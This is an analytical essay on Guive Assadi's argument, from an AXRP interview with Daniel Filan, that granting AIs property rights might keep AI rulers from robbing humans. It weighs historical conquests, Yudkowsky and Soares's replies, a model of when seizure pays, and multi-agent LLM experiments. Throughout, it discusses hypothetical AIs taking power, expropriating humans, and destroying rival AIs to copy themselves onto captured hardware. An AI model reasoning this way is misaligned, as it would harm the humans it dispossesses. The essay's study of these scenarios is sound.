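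His second example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without payment, seized peasants' crops and banned private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he said industrial output fell 80 percent and the grain harvest 40 percent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people.

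Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can explain only part of this. The Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so their failure is poor evidence about rulers who rob only those who produce nothing. Many rulers have robbed a separate group without frightening other owners.

Assadi concludes that large societies protect property because it helps people work together, which would be just as useful to AIs. He doesn't think respect for property depends on human instinct, because hunter-gatherers make successful hunters share their meat and sometimes murder those who refuse.

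He gives AIs a further reason to protect humans. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. All of them work, while humans live on what they own. The A models can expect newer ones to replace them, after which they too will live on their savings. If the AIs have by then decided that useless owners lose their property, the A models will lose their savings under a rule they helped to make.

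Workers have the same reason to spare retirees. For AIs, the argument assumes that they keep improving after they take power, and that an old AI goes on existing as an owner. An AI that could upgrade itself would have less to fear. Assadi suggests that people might be able to upgrade themselves too, but Filan thinks this would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to improve, and nobody designed the human brain.

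If AIs had property rights, a company could no longer keep what its AI earned, so Assadi expects companies would work harder to build AIs that want to pay back the cost of their training. Filan objected that a company able to instil that wish could probably make the AI want anything else its owners liked, and would not need property rights for protection. Assadi answered that later generations of AI might drift from the first generation's values.

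### Three rules that would leave humans out

Assadi accepts that AIs would have no reason to respect human property if they could easily switch to a rule that protected only themselves. He considers three such rules.

One is that a single AI owns everything. An AI that could do all its own work would not care whether anyone else felt safe investing. For one AI to get that far ahead, he thinks, AI would probably have to improve itself in a sudden burst. Such a burst requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the efficiency of the software. He thinks there is about an even chance that recent AI research meets this condition. But during a burst, AIs would have to make do with existing chips and produce all their own data, so he puts the chance of a burst happening at only 5 to 10 percent.

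Another possible rule is that only beings with superhuman skill at coordination may own things. If AIs could make perfect agreements with each other, they might not need property rights. Assadi doubts that AIs could read each other well enough to make such agreements. He also expects AIs to differ in skill, so a rule based on coordination skill would exclude many of them along with humans.

He also doesn't think a large difference in skill leads to robbery. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his stock. But Amazon has no army, and a court would punish it for stealing. The ice cream seller is safe partly because a government has power over both him and Amazon, whereas nobody would have power over AI rulers.

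The last rule is that AIs may own property and humans may not. Assadi replies that the world could divide in many other ways, including into mixed groups of humans and AIs, and that most divisions never lead to war. He thinks AIs are most likely to unite against humans if humans treat them as slaves. In 1804, after Haiti's slaves had won their freedom, their leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained. Giving AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs less important.

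That is a reasonable answer about war, but AI rulers could adopt this rule without a war or a grievance.

### What conquerors took

People who worry about AI often point to conquests by societies with better technology. Assadi replies that such conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Spanish gave noble titles to members of the Aztec royal family, which made Mexico easier to govern. In a story Assadi told Filan, the Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn their farms into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the people instead. But these conquerors spared people who could govern or farm for them, and AI rulers might not need humans to do either.

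Assadi thinks removing the Cherokee was a mistake even for the United States' own interests. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native nations to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson broke the government's agreements and took the land anyway. Other Native nations then had little reason to negotiate, which made later wars more costly. But the United States still got the land, and its settlers went on trusting their own titles, since those who lost faith in its promises were mostly people whose land it would take next.

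Jefferson's plan is not very reassuring either. Assadi told Filan that the plan involved partly forced sales and would have left the nations with perhaps a tenth of their land. He thinks it made economic sense, though he did not call it just. AI rulers who followed the same reasoning could take nine tenths of what humans own.

Tasmania is the only clear case he knows of in which taking everything benefited the takers. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. He says Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no government to negotiate with. Colonists killed many of the islanders, and the authorities moved most of the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where the majority died.

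Assadi blames the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared system of property. The second explanation is doubtful. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, persuaded many of the survivors to move, so the two sides could evidently reach agreements. The islanders could not make the colony treat them well afterwards. (He also describes them as practically extinct, but many people in Tasmania today are their descendants.)

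He expects AIs to be different because they will develop inside human society. Their skills are uneven, so they will work alongside people for a long time and hold property under the same laws. Once human labour is worthless, they will be stuck with the property system they inherited from humans. But Ireland's Catholic landowners and England's commoners lost property to people who lived under the same legal system and had used it for generations.

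### Hens and mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it is hard to predict whether there will be several AIs of similar ability. If there are, they say, the AIs may need property rights among themselves but could leave humans out.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could watch another AI take a human's property and still trust it to respect the property of AIs, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. The first AI might also be able to inspect the second one's mind, so it would not have to guess from how the second one treated humans.

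Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require humans to carry out the mice's decisions. Nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end, but the humans would surely end up in control. They think a world in which AIs do everything and humans own almost everything would be just as unstable.

In the interview, Assadi said that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he took from the researcher Katja Grace. Humans can understand offers, so AIs could trade with them. Filan pointed out that AIs may organise their affairs in ways that humans can't follow, just as ants can't follow how a company works. Assadi thought humans could still take part at the levels they did understand, as the ice cream seller does.

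Filan then asked about pigs, arguing that if fear of setting a bad example restrained the strong, people who expect to live under more powerful AIs should have stopped killing animals. Yet he doubts that even a majority of people working on AI risk are vegetarian. Assadi replied that animals kill each other, so humans who kill them break no shared rule. He added that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. But people working on AI risk have thought about it, and most of them apparently still eat meat.

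The city of mice conflicts less with Assadi's view than it seems to. He also expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property, because they will earn more than humans and invest their earnings. But he disputes that they would take the small part left to humans. Similarly, people might not bother to evict mice from a shed, even though they would never let them own a city.

### Robbing only the useless

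Filan's main objection is that AIs could rob only those who produce nothing, so every AI that was still productive would be safe. Assadi answers that all of them may become obsolete one day. Filan finds continued progress plausible but thinks that some AIs might eventually be as good as possible and so have no successors to fear.

The best AIs might still depend on weaker ones. Suppose the best AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do 40 percent. Assadi thinks that if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay, which could cost the best AIs more than the human property was worth.

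Filan replied that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. Small models might also be the cheapest way to do simple jobs, in which case the winners would have to rebuild the ones they destroyed. The two agreed that nobody knows how well the owners of valuable computers could protect them from sabotage.

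Even if robbery never made sense for AIs as a whole, one of them might try it. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of seizing something, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. If each AI acted independently, the chance that at least one would seize something would be about 39 percent with 100 AIs and 92 percent with 500. Assadi hoped that AIs would police each other, but he found the possibility that one might break ranks somewhat concerning.

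He guesses that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His estimate doesn't cover smaller losses, and he expects some people to lose their property in future wars and revolutions.

### How much danger would stop the AIs?

The dispute is largely about how much AIs would endanger their own property by robbing humans. Suppose, for illustration, that humans own a share h of all wealth and N equally rich AIs own the rest, so each AI has (1 − h)/N. If the AIs seize all human property and divide it equally, each gains h/N. But the seizure also adds Δ to the probability that each AI will later be robbed.

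If the AI can spend or hide its loot before anyone comes for it, it risks only what it owned before. Its expected loss is then Δ(1 − h)/N, and it opposes the seizure when

Δ > h/(1 − h)

If it would also lose the loot, its expected loss is Δ/N, and it opposes the seizure when Δ > h. The number of AIs makes no difference in either case.

| Human share of wealth (h) | Added risk needed if the loot is safe | Added risk needed if the AI could lose everything |
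|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 1% |

Seizing human property is less tempting to an AI when humans own a smaller share. If humans own half of everything and the AI would be sure to keep what it seized, even the certainty of losing its original property would only make it indifferent. If humans own 1 percent, an added risk of just over 1 percent of losing that property is enough to make it oppose the seizure. Mice that own a city are like the humans who own half, and Alaskans, who have well under 1 percent of American wealth, are like the humans who own 1 percent.

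Human owners would then be in most danger early on. If AIs took power while humans still owned 90 percent of everything, even a strong fear that they would lose their own property next would hardly restrain the AIs. If AIs had first acquired 99 percent through earning and saving, a slight fear might be enough. This supports Assadi's case for letting AIs acquire property before they are strong enough to take it, though that wealth could also help them become that strong.

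Lower output would also deter seizure. If taking human property frightened AIs into investing less, and total wealth fell by more than the human share, the AIs would lose even if none of them was ever robbed. If the strongest AIs owned 60 percent of all wealth and could take the 1 percent owned by humans, a strike would deter them if it cost more than about 1.6 percent of what they would then own.

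Whether human owners are protected depends on the size of Δ. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the AIs would go on to rob a second group, and a 10 percent chance that a given AI would belong to it. Then Δ is 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent. This protects humans if they own 1 percent of all wealth but not if they own 5 percent. Now suppose the AIs agree that only humans lose their property, and the chance of a second robbery falls to 2 percent. Δ is then 0.2 percent, and the AIs would take humans' property even if it were only 1 percent of all wealth.

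AIs that wanted to rob humans would have good reason to make the rule "take only from humans" rather than "take only from useless owners". The first rule is much safer for AIs, because any of them might become useless one day but none will become human. It is also easy to apply. Companies that mixed humans and AIs, or people who had merged with machines, might blur the line, but a register could still list which owners were human.

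A weak AI might fear that strong AIs would take its property after taking humans' property. But humans with almost no power couldn't help protect it, unlike the coalition members with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Letting humans keep their property would make a weak AI safer only if the strong AIs cared about precedent.

### What experiments with AI agents can tell us

Nobody has measured Δ. A few researchers have put language models into small artificial societies, but none of the experiments described here tested whether AIs would protect idle owners.

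In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues gave agents run by a language model food and land and let them farm, trade or rob each other. The agents fought at first. Then weaker ones began to submit to stronger ones in return for protection, until they all accepted a single ruler and lived mostly in peace. This outcome closely follows the theory of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose work was very likely in the model's training data, and the researchers had given the agents human-like drives.

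Giorgio Piatti and colleagues studied rule-making among AI agents in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one scenario, five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent chose how much to catch, and the agents then discussed what to do next. The remaining fish doubled by the following month, up to the lake's limit, so each agent could have caught 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed. Across the resources tested, even the best model sustained the resource for the full 12 months in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents did worse when they couldn't talk to each other.

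Those models are much weaker than the ones of late 2026, so the failure rate is out of date. The agents also shared a lake that none of them owned, so they had no property to steal.

A closer test would include a group that owned a lot and did no work, and let the other agents vote to take its property. In some runs, the rule they voted on would apply to anyone who stopped working, and in others only to a class that no voter could join. If voters were much more willing to take property from the fixed class, that would count against Assadi. But the agents would be playing for points, with nothing to lose after the game ended.
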